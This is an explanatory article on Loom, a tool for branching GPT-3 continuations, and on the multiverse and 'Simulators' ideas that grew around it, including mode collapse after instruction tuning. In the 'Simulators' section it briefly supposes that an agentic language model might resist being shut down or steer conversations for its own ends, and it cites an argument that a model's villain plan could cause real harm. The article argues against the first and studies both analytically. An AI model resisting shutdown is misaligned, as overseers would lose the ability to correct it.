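# Loom and the branching exploration of GPT outputs

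## What Loom is and how it came to be built

The documentation site *loom* describes Loom as "an interface for writing branching texts with generative language models". A person types a passage, a language model produces several continuations, and the program keeps them all in a tree that the person can read, prune and extend. The pseudonymous researcher janus built Loom for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and presented it on the blog generative.ink in the post "Loom: interface to the multiverse".

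Most of the interest in Loom today comes from ideas that developed around it. janus described a language model as a generator of a "multiverse" of texts and later, in the 2022 essay "Simulators", as a simulator of processes like those that produced its training data. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and janus chose Loom as the prototype for the tools they wanted for AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. These ideas all depend on how a language model produces text, especially the fact that it rarely produces the same text twice.

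### Why one prompt gives many texts

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text (the prompt), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating this loop a few dozen or a few hundred times. Practitioners call the random draw sampling and the resulting text a continuation. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), the paper that came out alongside Loom, starts from this loop. Because each draw is random, running the loop twice from the same prompt can produce two different texts.

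*First Cloth* (2026) records the first test of coloom, a later Loom-like program, and includes real numbers for this. The prompt was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model was a base version of GPT-4. The log-probabilities below come from that test, and raising *e* to each one gives the percentages.

| Next token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
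| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as | −3.78 | 2.3% |

The most likely next word has only a 15% chance, and the top five together have about 36%. A single request in the test produced two continuations. One began with "working" and became a romance between the machine and a woman called Becky. The other began with "as", which was outside the top five, and became a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes more and more alone. On these figures, two independent draws would agree on the first token less than 6% of the time, and even then they could diverge at any later token.

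GPT-3 was originally a base model, trained only to predict the next token, with no further training to act as an assistant. The *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, written for a printed collection of janus's posts, contrasts base models with the fixed chatbot personas of the ChatGPT series. A base model treats a question as the start of some document, and an answer is only one possible continuation. This makes it awkward as an assistant but gives it the variety that a branching program like Loom needs. janus reports using base models almost exclusively.

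A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Text that no longer fits in the window has no effect on the next token. janus's largest tree is about 10,000 pages long and its longest branch is about 300, so for most of that branch the model was working from only the most recent text.

### From AI Dungeon to Loom

janus tells the origin story in an appendix to *Cyborgism* called "Testimony of a Cyborg". It begins in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 and was, by janus's account, the only public way to reach the model at the time. The game cast the model as a dungeon master who trades turns with a player. janus dropped that format quickly and let the model write mostly without interruption, stepping in only to make small edits or to regenerate a passage. The results were chaotic. Pieces that began as historical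 simulations slid into surrealism, science fiction and horror.

The retry button, which discarded the last output and generated a new one, proved useful. janus found that GPT-3's first attempt was typically far worse than what it could produce with luck or enough retries, each of which took 15 seconds. If one continuation in ten is worth keeping, a single attempt has a 10% chance of producing one, while a dozen attempts have about a 72% chance of producing at least one.

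Retrying often produced several continuations of the same passage that looked worth following, but AI Dungeon kept only one. janus saved the others by hand, at first in linked Google documents. The documents multiplied too fast, so janus began copying outputs into a branching diagram in a canvas app. To return to an old branch, janus still had to gather its text from several places and paste it together.

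This led janus to want three features, in order of priority: generating a batch of completions and seeing them side by side, saving branches automatically in a tree with a way to navigate it, and editing the whole prompt like an ordinary document. A homemade web app provided the first and third features but not the tree. It used browser automation to operate many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen completions of one prompt at a time.

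The writing improved so much at this point that janus half suspected AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, though it hadn't. The account is one person's recollection from more than two years later, without measurements, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It is easy to believe the writing did improve, since janus had gone from slow single retries to choosing among twelve candidates at a glance.

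The name seems to come from one of these sessions, in which a character broke off a fight scene to explain how reality is woven and mentioned a "Loom of Time". janus forked the story and nudged another character into asking for more. In one of the branches that followed, the model produced an operating manual for the device, with interface concepts and principles for its operator. The appendix states that the manual could not have appeared without all the choices janus had already made about which text to keep, though janus had not planned on a manual or on that story. In janus's account, the wish list came before the manual, so the manual seems to have contributed a name and a set of images for something janus already needed. OpenAI then gave janus access to GPT-3 through its API, which lets a user's own program query the model directly, and janus built Loom.

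The generative.ink post makes the same complaint as the appendix, but in more practical terms and without the prophecy. *Multiverse Writing*, a short article about Loom and the paper, quotes the post's explanation at length. janus credits AI Dungeon for its pinned memory, its store of facts about the game world and its automatic summaries, but says it lacks branching, "a great power multiplier for co-writing with language models". A player could duplicate an adventure to try another path, but nothing recorded that the two copies had split from the same point, and after a few splits the copies became hard to keep track of. janus used Loom for all GPT-3-assisted writing, as well as for brainstorming and trying out prompts. It was a personal tool that had little documentation and was not especially user-friendly, though anyone with an OpenAI key was welcome to test it. The post's page title,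 which the bookmarking service Glasp preserves, includes the name Moire.

### What is on the screen

The basic unit in Loom is the node, a stretch of text of any length. Each node except the root has a parent, the text that comes before it, and may have any number of children, the texts that could come after. Reading from the root of the tree down to any node gives one version of the story.

Reynolds and McDonell describe two views of the tree. The read view shows a single path as continuous prose, so a writer can ignore the tree for a while. The visualize view draws the tree itself. According to socketteer's *loom*, the program's public code repository, users can open and close nodes in this view, edit them in place, and rearrange the connections. The repository documents the program as it grew over several years, so some features it lists were not in the version described in the paper.

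Trees get large quickly, and much of the interface is for managing their size. Hoisting makes a chosen node the temporary root and hides the rest of the tree. Bookmarks mark places worth returning to, and chapters divide a long work into named parts. Splitting cuts one node into two at a chosen point. If a continuation is good for forty words and then goes wrong, the writer can split it after the fortieth word and generate again from there, keeping the bad ending as an unused sibling of the new text. Merging joins a node to its parent or its children when they no longer need to be separate.

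Memory is text that is added to the model's context window along with the story but doesn't appear in the story itself. A writer can set it differently at different nodes, so if a character dies in one branch and survives in another, each branch can have its own reminder. The repository also lists controls for individual tokens that let a user select a word in the text and step through alternatives to which the model had assigned high probabilities, as well as a "block multiverse" display that shows many possible next tokens at once.

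Reynolds and McDonell also allow a node to have several parents, so that different storylines can lead into one shared passage, though the result is then not strictly a tree. Unrelated work five years later also found a good reason to want this. *Beyond One Output* (2026) introduces Grove, a tool for comparing many outputs of a language model. Its developers first tried a tree display and found it easy to read and good at showing which outputs shared an opening. But it failed with outputs that diverge and later return to the same structure or phrasing, which the developers describe as common, so they switched to a graph. In Loom, the writer has to notice when storylines converge and connect them by hand.

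### A working session

janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing many candidates and discarding those that fail some test; here the test is a person reading.

A session starts with a prompt, which janus seldom writes as an instruction. To explore an idea about alignment, janus might put it in a story, a comment thread or a page from a manual, so that the model has a document to continue. The writer then asks for several continuations, and each appears as a child of the current node. janus keeps generating until one is good enough, which takes fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes around a hundred. The writer steps through the continuations with the arrow keys and chooses one.

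The writer then usually makes a small repair, such as deleting a clause, splitting the node where the text starts to drift, or typing the first half of a sentence and leaving the rest to the model. janus's own additions are often no longer than half a sentence, and sometimes a single word. After the repair, the writer generates again and deliberately chooses the next branch point, which is seldom more than a paragraph away, so a page of finished text may involve several rounds of selection. The rejected siblings stay in the tree, where the writer can return to them later.

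Loom removes the copying and pasting that janus did in 2020, and most of the waiting, but someone still has to read and judge all the candidate paragraphs. With five candidates per paragraph, a text of twenty paragraphs means reading a hundred.

### Evidence from other users

Nearly everything above comes from the person who built Loom and used it for hours a day, and there is little evidence about anyone else's experience. Reynolds and McDonell wanted such an interface to give writers "a sense of creative superpowers" while encouraging them to step in as much as they liked. In support, they offer their own early insights from developing and testing the program.

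A tool like this could also work against that ambition. If generating text is easy and editing it is a chore, a writer may let the model carry on and contribute little. This is one reason to care about the third item on janus's wish list, a prompt that can be edited throughout. Passivity would be hard to spot, though. janus writes very little by hand but claims to steer the model precisely by choosing between branches. That may be true, but the model can write nearly every word for both a passive user and a highly skilled one, and a reader couldn't tell from the finished text which kind of user produced it.

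*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a formal user study of a tool with a similar name but a different idea of what a branch is. The word "multiverse" comes from statistics. In a multiverse analysis, researchers rerun the same study under every defensible set of choices (which outliers to drop, which variables to adjust for) and report how the conclusion changes. The paper applies this idea to open-ended questions. A user who asks whether we should fear death first chooses whether to treat death as total annihilation or as a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further choices and eventually to an answer, and the user can go back and choose differently. The system checks for missing or overlapping options and repairs them, and an expert in each domain helped calibrate it. MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* offers a selection of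 these trees, on prompts that the study's participants chose.

A branch in the conceptual multiverse is a labeled decision, whereas a branch in Loom is raw text, so the reader has to work out why two branches differ. In the coloom example, "working" and "as" led to very different stories, one a romance and the other much bleaker, but nobody listing the story's meaningful decisions would have included that choice of words. Loom reveals differences that no one thought to ask about, but it is poor at explaining them, which is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what an answer assumes.

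Fifteen people took part, across philosophy, poetry and the annotation of AI behaviour. The philosophy participants developed their ideas with ChatGPT and wrote an essay, then revised it after using the new system. The annotators wrote a specification of how an assistant should handle a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after working through a conceptual multiverse. Participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and understand how different answers related. But they always used the ordinary method first, so some of the benefit may come simply from returning to the work. The findings also don't transfer directly to Loom, because its branches don't have labels showing the decisions behind them.

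### Later looms

Other developers have rebuilt Loom repeatedly, generally to fit it into software they already used. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* adds Loom to a popular note-taking program. When the user presses Ctrl+Space anywhere in a note, the plugin generates a set number of children from that point. A sidebar shows the tree. The plugin's description still recommends it for exploratory work with base models.

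Another Obsidian plugin, from 2023, works on Obsidian's canvas, where notes are cards joined by arrows. *Branching Text Generation in Obsidian* explains that the plugin assembles each prompt by following the arrows backwards from the selected card. An instruction, some examples and a draft can sit on separate cards and all feed the same new text, and moving the arrows changes the prompt. This is a simple version of the node with several parents. In May 2024, mdegans (2024) released *weave multiversal writing tool*, a Rust program that supports several model backends. socketteer also updated the original Loom with instructions for running open models such as Llama 3 on one's own computer, so users don't have to depend on OpenAI to keep offering a base model.

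Coloom, the source of the probabilities in the table above, dates from June 2026 and adds more authors to the tree. According to *First Cloth*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 built the program's backend in a day, from a plan written by a developer named Clément and another Claude model. The first tree has four nodes. Clément wrote the opening line, the GPT-4 base model wrote the two continuations, and Claude added a short closing remark to the romance. Coloom's export file records who wrote each node and which tokens the base model might have drawn instead.

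## The idea that a language model generates a multiverse

In their February 2021 paper, Reynolds and McDonell treat the tree of drafts as a description of the model itself, not just a convenient way to store text. They call the tree of texts that a model could generate from a prompt a multiverse, and the model a multiverse generator. Loom shows only the small part of the tree that someone has sampled. In the generative.ink post "Language models are multiverse generators", janus also makes this case, comparing the model to a law of physics because it takes the present state of a text and yields possible futures with a weight for each.

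### The probability of a branch

The weight of a branch is its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the branch. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) weights sampled continuations by a product of this kind. One of its examples makes a good small tree: "Billy woke up in a" can continue with "hotel" or "spaceship", which lead to very different stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only a few tokens are possible at each step.

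| First token | Second token | Probability of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| hotel (0.6) | room (0.5) | 0.30 |
| hotel (0.6) | lobby (0.3) | 0.18 |
| hotel (0.6) | bathtub (0.2) | 0.12 |
| spaceship (0.4) | alone (0.9) | 0.36 |
| spaceship (0.4) | again (0.1) | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the five branches add up to 1. The most probable branch is "spaceship alone", even though "spaceship" is the less probable first word, so a program that always took the most likely next token would end up on a hotel branch instead. Long branches all have tiny probabilities, even when every word is predictable. A branch of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has about one chance in 38,000 of being generated.

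*Exploring the Multiverse of Large Language Models* describes the model as creating the multiverse and the decoding strategy, the rule for picking tokens, as selecting a world. The decoding strategy often changes the probabilities of the branches too. A common setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "hotel" rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Other settings discard unlikely tokens, along with every branch that would have followed them. A Loom user explores the tree that the model and these settings produce together.

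### The analogy with physics

The physics comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* divides the theory into two parts. One part gives the universe a single quantum state that evolves by the Schrödinger equation, and the other connects that state to what people experience. According to the encyclopedia, every possible outcome of an experiment happens, each in a different world, but an observer sees only one.

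The analogy compares the model to the equation, the prompt to the present state and the continuations to the worlds. It holds to this extent because both systems have a fixed rule that takes a present state and yields many futures, each with a weight.

The rules are quite different, though. The Schrödinger equation works with amplitudes, numbers that can be negative or complex, and squaring the size of an amplitude gives a probability. If two routes lead to the same outcome with amplitudes of ½ and −½, they cancel and the outcome never happens, though either route alone would have given it a 25% chance. Physicists call this interference. A language model has only ordinary probabilities, which can't cancel. Two different sequences of tokens can produce the same words, because a word can be one token or several pieces, but then their probabilities add. The analogy is closer once Everett's worlds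 have separated, because they hardly interfere after that.

In the many-worlds picture, every outcome happens whether or not anyone looks, but a language model computes only the branches that someone requests. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern points out that showing a player all the branches would mean paying for many samples that nobody reads. Gwern describes the same tree using Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book, instead of quantum mechanics. Each choice of continuation leads to a different part of the library.

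Unlike an observer in Everett's universe, a Loom user can also go back and read the other branches. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) mentions this ability. It also describes sampling a token, which is drawing from an ordinary distribution, as collapsing a superposition. Everett's interpretation was an attempt to do without collapse, so the vocabulary mixes rival accounts of quantum mechanics. This doesn't weaken the paper's argument about language models, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on the physics.

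Reynolds and McDonell borrow a second comparison from the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined a virtual reality generator that could render any physically possible environment and respond to its user's actions. They see language models as a first approximation of this generator. A prompt describes a situation, and the model generates what might follow, even from an action that no author prepared for. But a language model only has to continue the text plausibly, not respond correctly as Deutsch's generator must. If a character hides a key and the passage later drops out of the context window, the model has no record of where the key is.

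### Many futures and many presents

Reynolds and McDonell distinguish dynamic multiplicity, in which one situation has many possible futures, from interpretational multiplicity, in which one text fits many possible situations.

Both appear in the story opening "At the altar, the nurse and", from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026). In one possible future the wedding goes ahead, and in another someone runs out of the church. The words also leave open what is already true. The nurse may be a man or a woman, and may be getting married or kneeling beside a guest who has fainted. If the next word is "his", the reader learns that the nurse has probably been a man all along.

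According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, a model is also uncertain about what comes next because it usually can't tell which process wrote the text so far. Its prediction is therefore a weighted blend of the predictions for several candidate processes. Suppose the opening has a 0.8 chance of coming from a romance and a 0.2 chance of coming from a medical thriller. If "paramedics" would come next with probability 0.01 in the romance and 0.3 in the thriller, the blend gives it 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068. Once "paramedics" appears, the chance that the text is a thriller rises from 0.2 to about 0.88. An ideal predictor would do these calculations, but whether real models behave as though they do is a separate question.

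### Deciding where to branch

The complete tree is too large to generate. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt has about 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. A program that grows a tree automatically therefore needs a rule for where to split. Splitting into a fixed number of branches at fixed intervals wastes effort where only one continuation is plausible and leaves out good options where there are many.

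Reynolds and McDonell propose adaptive branching instead. At each point, the program collects different next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each. For example, the program might use a threshold of 0.9 and collect the most probable tokens first. After "Once upon a", the token "time" might have a probability of 0.99, which passes the threshold alone, so the program starts one branch. At another point, the top four tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two total 0.8 and the third brings this to 0.95, so the program starts three branches and drops the fourth token.

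The losses add up over a long text. With a threshold of 0.9, each step can discard up to a tenth of the remaining probability, so after ten steps the tree may cover as little as 35% of the total probability. *vitaliya's Shortform* describes trees that instead cover a known share of the probability of complete outputs. One way to build them is to extend the most probable branches first. In Billy's tree, the four most probable branches cover 96%, so everything left out has at most a 4% chance. The number of possible sequences still grows exponentially, which makes the method slow.

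A threshold also measures uncertainty about the next word, but a writer probably cares more about the story. Three synonyms for "red" could produce three branches that all tell the same story, while a token with a 5% chance could change the story and never get a branch. Bigelow and colleagues looked for such turning points, which they call forking tokens, in GPT-3.5's answers on seven tasks. They generated one answer, went back to each token in it, swapped in the likely alternatives and sampled many new endings from each. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden shifts in the final answers.

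In one question about an actor, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which the model almost always answered Mia Sara. Some forks came at important words, others at punctuation marks or even spaces. The method finds forks that a probability threshold misses, but it requires sampling a batch of endings for every alternative at every token. It is easier to apply to a question with a definite answer than to a novel, where someone must first decide what counts as a different outcome.

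### The block multiverse view

Loom's block multiverse view shows each possible next token as a block whose area is proportional to its probability. It then divides that token's share among the tokens that could follow it. This lets a user compare probabilities without reading a list of numbers. The name echoes the "block universe" in physics, the idea that all moments of time exist together.

In Billy's tree, "spaceship" would take up 40% of the first column. In the second column, "alone" would fill 90% of that share, or 36% of the whole height. Three tokens in a row at 10% each leave a block with 0.1% of the height, which is too thin to read, so the user needs to be able to zoom in. In socketteer's instructions, the user first clicks "Wavefunction" to open the view, then "Propagate" to draw the blocks. Clicking on a block enlarges it to fill the frame. The instructions call this renormalizing,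 because the probabilities inside the block have to add up to 1 again. If the user clicks on "spaceship", the program divides everything inside by 0.4, and "alone" grows from 36% to 90% of the height. "Propagate" then draws the tokens that follow.

A user can also paste in a text's actual continuation, and Loom colors that path black. This reveals how much probability the model assigned to what the author wrote, which a few sampled branches can't show.

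### Whether a chess engine would count

A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the multiverse framing natural but worried that its appeal came from people's ability to read meaning into text. Many other systems also branch. For example, the chess engine Stockfish scores each legal move, and the softmax formula can turn those scores into probabilities. Repeating this for every reply produces a huge branching structure of weighted futures. The structure isn't strictly a tree, since different moves can lead to the same position, but that seems a minor difference. On this view, the statement "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" is just as true, though nobody would find it beautiful.

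This seems right as an objection to dynamic multiplicity alone. Shanahan and colleagues' discussion of the game of 20 questions suggests a reply on behalf of interpretational multiplicity, though they weren't writing about chess. In the game, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The branches then differ on which object the chatbot had supposedly chosen at the start. Two continuations of a chess game can't conflict in this way, because the position they branch from is there on the board.

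However, the commenter's list also included a poker program. Poker has hidden cards, and every bet changes which hands an opponent is likely to hold. Poker therefore has interpretational multiplicity too, so the reply doesn't show that language models are unique. Language models do have a much wider range of possibilities. A player's two hidden cards in Texas hold 'em form one of 1,326 combinations, whereas the unstated facts behind a paragraph can be anything that people write about.

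Poker programs also track those combinations explicitly, but there is evidence that language models often don't track possibilities so systematically. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in each trial whether it was one particular number, with 200 trials per number. If a model had settled on a number, or kept a consistent set of weights over all ten as the superposition picture suggests, its chances of answering "yes" to the ten questions would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, because they answered "no" to practically every number.

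One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, close to the right total, but this looks like luck, since the same model scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. In a longer game about a secret object, it contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. None of the 17 models was a base model, so the results may not carry over to the models janus preferred. But they are evidence against assuming that a model has a coherent set of possible presents behind its text just because a reader can imagine one.

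### The tree without the physics

Rios-Sialer defines the tree without quantum mechanics. Each node is a string of tokens, and each edge adds one token and carries its probability. The leaves are complete texts, and their probabilities add up to 1, assuming for simplicity that every text ends. Any opening has its own subtree, with its own probabilities. Two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in the probabilities on its edges. This lends considerable support to the chess objection, since everything a model has learned is in those probabilities, and a program that picked tokens at random would have the same tree as GPT-3.

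The definition also offers a way to study how a model interprets text without guessing at its internal states. Rios-Sialer adopts an earlier proposal to represent the meaning of an opening by the distribution of its continuations. "2+1=" and "1+2=" mean the same because they have the same answers. "Should I get a cat?" and its Spanish translation have the same meaning for a model only if it answers yes equally often in both languages.

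The nurse at the altar comes from an experiment on this principle. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short love story about a nurse, gave it different opening words to continue from, and collected 201 stories for each opening. Three other models judged the nurse's gender and the kind of couple in each story. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means that every judge found the feature in every story.

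| Fixed opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.033 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.199 |

The opening doesn't mention the nurse's gender, but nearly all the weight was on stories in which the nurse was a woman, so adding "her partner" made little difference. Adding "his partner" instead changed both the implied present and the futures, since stories about same-sex couples became much more common. In some stories, though, "his" referred to a new character, often a man called Marcus, and the nurse was still a woman. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an assistant model, and assistant training tends to reduce variety, so a base model might well have spread its weights more widely.

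## From branching texts to the "Simulators" essay

A tree of continuations shows which texts a model might produce, but it leaves open what kind of AI system the model is. janus took up that question in "Simulators", an essay from September 2022 written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Alignment researchers had mostly theorized about systems that pursue goals, and janus found that their categories fitted GPT badly. (In the essay, "GPT" means any model of this type trained on next-token prediction.)

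### Why the older categories don't fit

An agent acts to achieve a goal, and GPT can write like one. Given a prompt about a smuggler, it produces a plan for whom to bribe and how to get a visa. But it will write the border guard just as readily, and it will let either character fail if the story seems to be heading that way. janus traces this to training, in which the model assigns probabilities to the next token of existing text. The model doesn't generate text during this training, so it isn't rewarded for what its text brings about.

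Gwern had remarked that heavy users come to see GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. If this were literally true, GPT should steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict, try to improve its own predictions, and resist being shut down. janus sees no reason for next-token training to produce any of this behavior. The argument assumes inner alignment, meaning that training yields a model that just predicts. janus states this assumption explicitly and lists how to test it as an unsolved problem.

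An oracle is a system built to give true answers. GPT may not answer a question at all, and if the likely writer would get the answer wrong, a good prediction is wrong too. janus also thinks the oracle picture hides the importance of time. In the sentence "The answer is a question", each word is something to predict at one step and part of the prompt at the next, so the process can run indefinitely. This matters when someone wants GPT to solve a hard problem. They might ask for an article from the distant future that contains the solution, but a finished article leaves the model little room to work it out, so janus would rather have the model predict someone reasoning toward the answer.

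A genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. A suitable prompt can make GPT act as either, although it is trained to predict the next token rather than to fill these roles. The closest existing category is behavior cloning, which means learning a skill by imitating recorded examples. That term usually implies a single demonstrator, but GPT learns from a vast number of writers. Most prompts also describe situations that never appeared in its training text, so it has to combine what it learned in new ways.

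### The simulator and its simulacra

janus's answer is that GPT is a simulator, a predictive model that, sampled repeatedly, plays out processes like those that produced its training data. A character or process that appears in the text is a simulacrum. The model is like a law of physics in this picture, and the simulacra are like the things that obey it.

janus illustrates the difference with an exam. When a student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, since another student governed by the same laws may pass. In the same way, a bad answer from GPT may only show that one prompt produced a poor test-taker. janus reports that GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt looked like Python code. The drawback of this view is that it makes inability very hard to establish, because someone might always find a better prompt.

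The essay's most general claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a model that predicts chess games well should be able to play like a beginner by predicting the blunders a beginner would make.

The training penalty explains why such a model spreads probability over several continuations. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. If the true odds are those in Billy's tree, 60% for "hotel" and 40% for "spaceship", a model that predicts exactly those figures has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that puts 99% on "hotel" averages 1.85. A model therefore minimizes its average penalty by being as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An agent that only wanted the best outcome would not have this reason to spread probability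 over several options.

A reviewer on LessWrong objected that predicting text often requires something other than simulation. A hash function turns a string into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. A writer can compute the code from a string and place it before the string in a text, but a model reading in that order would have to reverse the function to predict the string, and simulating the writer wouldn't help. Another commenter replied that "GPT is a simulator" describes the sampling loop, in which the text is the state and the model supplies the rule for updating it, and not how the network computes that rule.

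The reply seems right about janus's definition, but the resulting claim is more modest than some of the essay's language suggests. janus also writes that training pushes a model to learn the underlying "physics" of its data. The essay gives no measurement of how much of this "physics" GPT-3 had learned.

### What changed after 2021

Much of this has a direct counterpart in the multiverse framing of Reynolds and McDonell's paper and janus's earlier blog post.

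| Multiverse framing (2021) | "Simulators" (2022) |
|---|---|
| The prompt is the present state of a text | The prompt sets a simulation's starting conditions |
| Repeated sampling extends a branch | The model is the rule that moves a simulation forward |
| Branches are possible continuations | Branches are trajectories a simulation could follow |
| One text fits many situations (interpretational multiplicity) | The model is uncertain which process is writing |

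The vocabulary of trees and branches had no term, though, for something that persists along a branch, such as a character who wants the same thing for fifty pages. "Simulators" calls this a simulacrum, and the term let janus turn a way of thinking about fiction into an argument about alignment. Asking whether GPT has goals may mean asking about a character, which can have them, or about the rule that extends the text, which on janus's account doesn't. janus suggests splitting other questions in the same way, including whether GPT is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. The model readily ends a scene and every character in it, which janus considers a partial form of corrigibility.

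None of this makes the model safe. janus cites an argument by the writer Veedrac that a model's actions can amount to those of an agent that kills people even if the model doesn't care about consequences. If somebody carries out a plan the model wrote for a fictional villain, the harm is the same whether or not the model cared about the outcome.

### How much came from Loom

janus says in "Simulators" that the word was never a conscious choice and came naturally after hours of playing with GPT. The appendix to *Cyborgism* gives the same origin for the essay's ideas, naming open-ended exploration of GPT-3 as their source, but adds that the model didn't help much with the writing. It did help a little. janus gave GPT-3 an early outline of the essay and spliced some of the output, marked as such, into the final text. janus also tested the name by having GPT infer a definition of "simulators"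 from a list that defined agents, oracles, genies and tools.

Neither statement is specifically about the branching tool. janus used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months, and part of that time was before Loom. The dramatic improvement in the writing began in that earlier period, with the app that had no tree.

The best evidence for Loom's own role is "Language Ex Machina", an essay that the base model code-davinci-002 wrote while janus chose branches in Loom and made occasional small edits. The initial prompt was little more than the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code". The essay describes a language model as moving a text forward in time, much as Schrödinger's equation does for a physical system. janus says that generating the tree for this essay helped form and articulate ideas central to the "Simulators" series, many of them still unpublished.

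However, janus was steering toward those ideas. The introduction describes the curation as a search for concepts that janus had never seen in writing but was sure existed, so it's hard to tell how much the model contributed when they appeared in the text. janus singles out "quantum poetics" as the most novel idea. It is roughly the idea that chance supplies much of the detail in our universe, as sampling does in a generated story. janus had already thought of this for GPT, but applying it to physics was new. The text also contains invented links and, as one reader complained, a fake Feynman quotation. janus had warned that not everything in it was true.

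The multiverse analogy itself apparently helped inspire Loom, according to *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a short LessWrong post recommending janus's blog.

Loom's tree could plausibly have contributed to "Simulators", because it's easier to separate a character from the model when a dozen alternatives are on the screen. janus once commented that seeing several completions at once made GPT's words less affecting than a person's, because each was plainly one of many possibilities. But other people reached similar views without Loom. Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents, and janus quotes him. There is good evidence that long use of GPT-3 led to "Simulators", though all of it is janus's own testimony. The evidence that branching made a distinct contribution is much weaker, since even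 a retry button can show that a character might have answered differently.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use that button to argue that a chatbot never settles on one character, but keeps a range of possible ones and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather like an improviser. In their game of twenty questions, the object stands for the chatbot's character, and regenerating the last reply can change the object that the chatbot names.

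Shanahan and colleagues also use this to explain some false statements. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. They would say the model is playing a well-informed person from 2018, rather than lying or making an honest mistake.

The regeneration test relies on a described case and gives no count of trials. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not choose an object at the start. But a human player who made up an answer at the end could also name a different object on each retry, so the test can't distinguish a simulator from a single agent that is improvising. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its possible characters. They also point out that a chatbot could write its object down in a hidden monologue, which would remove the effect without changing the underlying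 model.

The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2023 and cites both the 2021 multiverse paper and "Simulators". McDonell and Reynolds, two of its three authors, also wrote the 2021 paper, so the *Nature* paper isn't an independent endorsement. It is mainly about base models, and it warns that the training used to make chatbots safer can reduce their creativity.

### How assistant training narrows the tree

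janus had described this loss of variety in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The post compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", davinci went in many directions. The newer model kept replying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% confidence in each token. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

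Raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, made little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. janus also tried editing a reply partway through and letting the model continue from there. The model often adjusted to the edit for a sentence or so, then returned to nearly the same ending, which janus called an attractor. A Loom user who met one could keep branching and still end up in the same place. The prompt mattered a great deal, though. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

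The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to reward the kind they prefer. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus changed the original post's title and apologized for helping to spread the error. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on outputs that raters had given the top score. The observations still stand, but they no longer support the original explanation.

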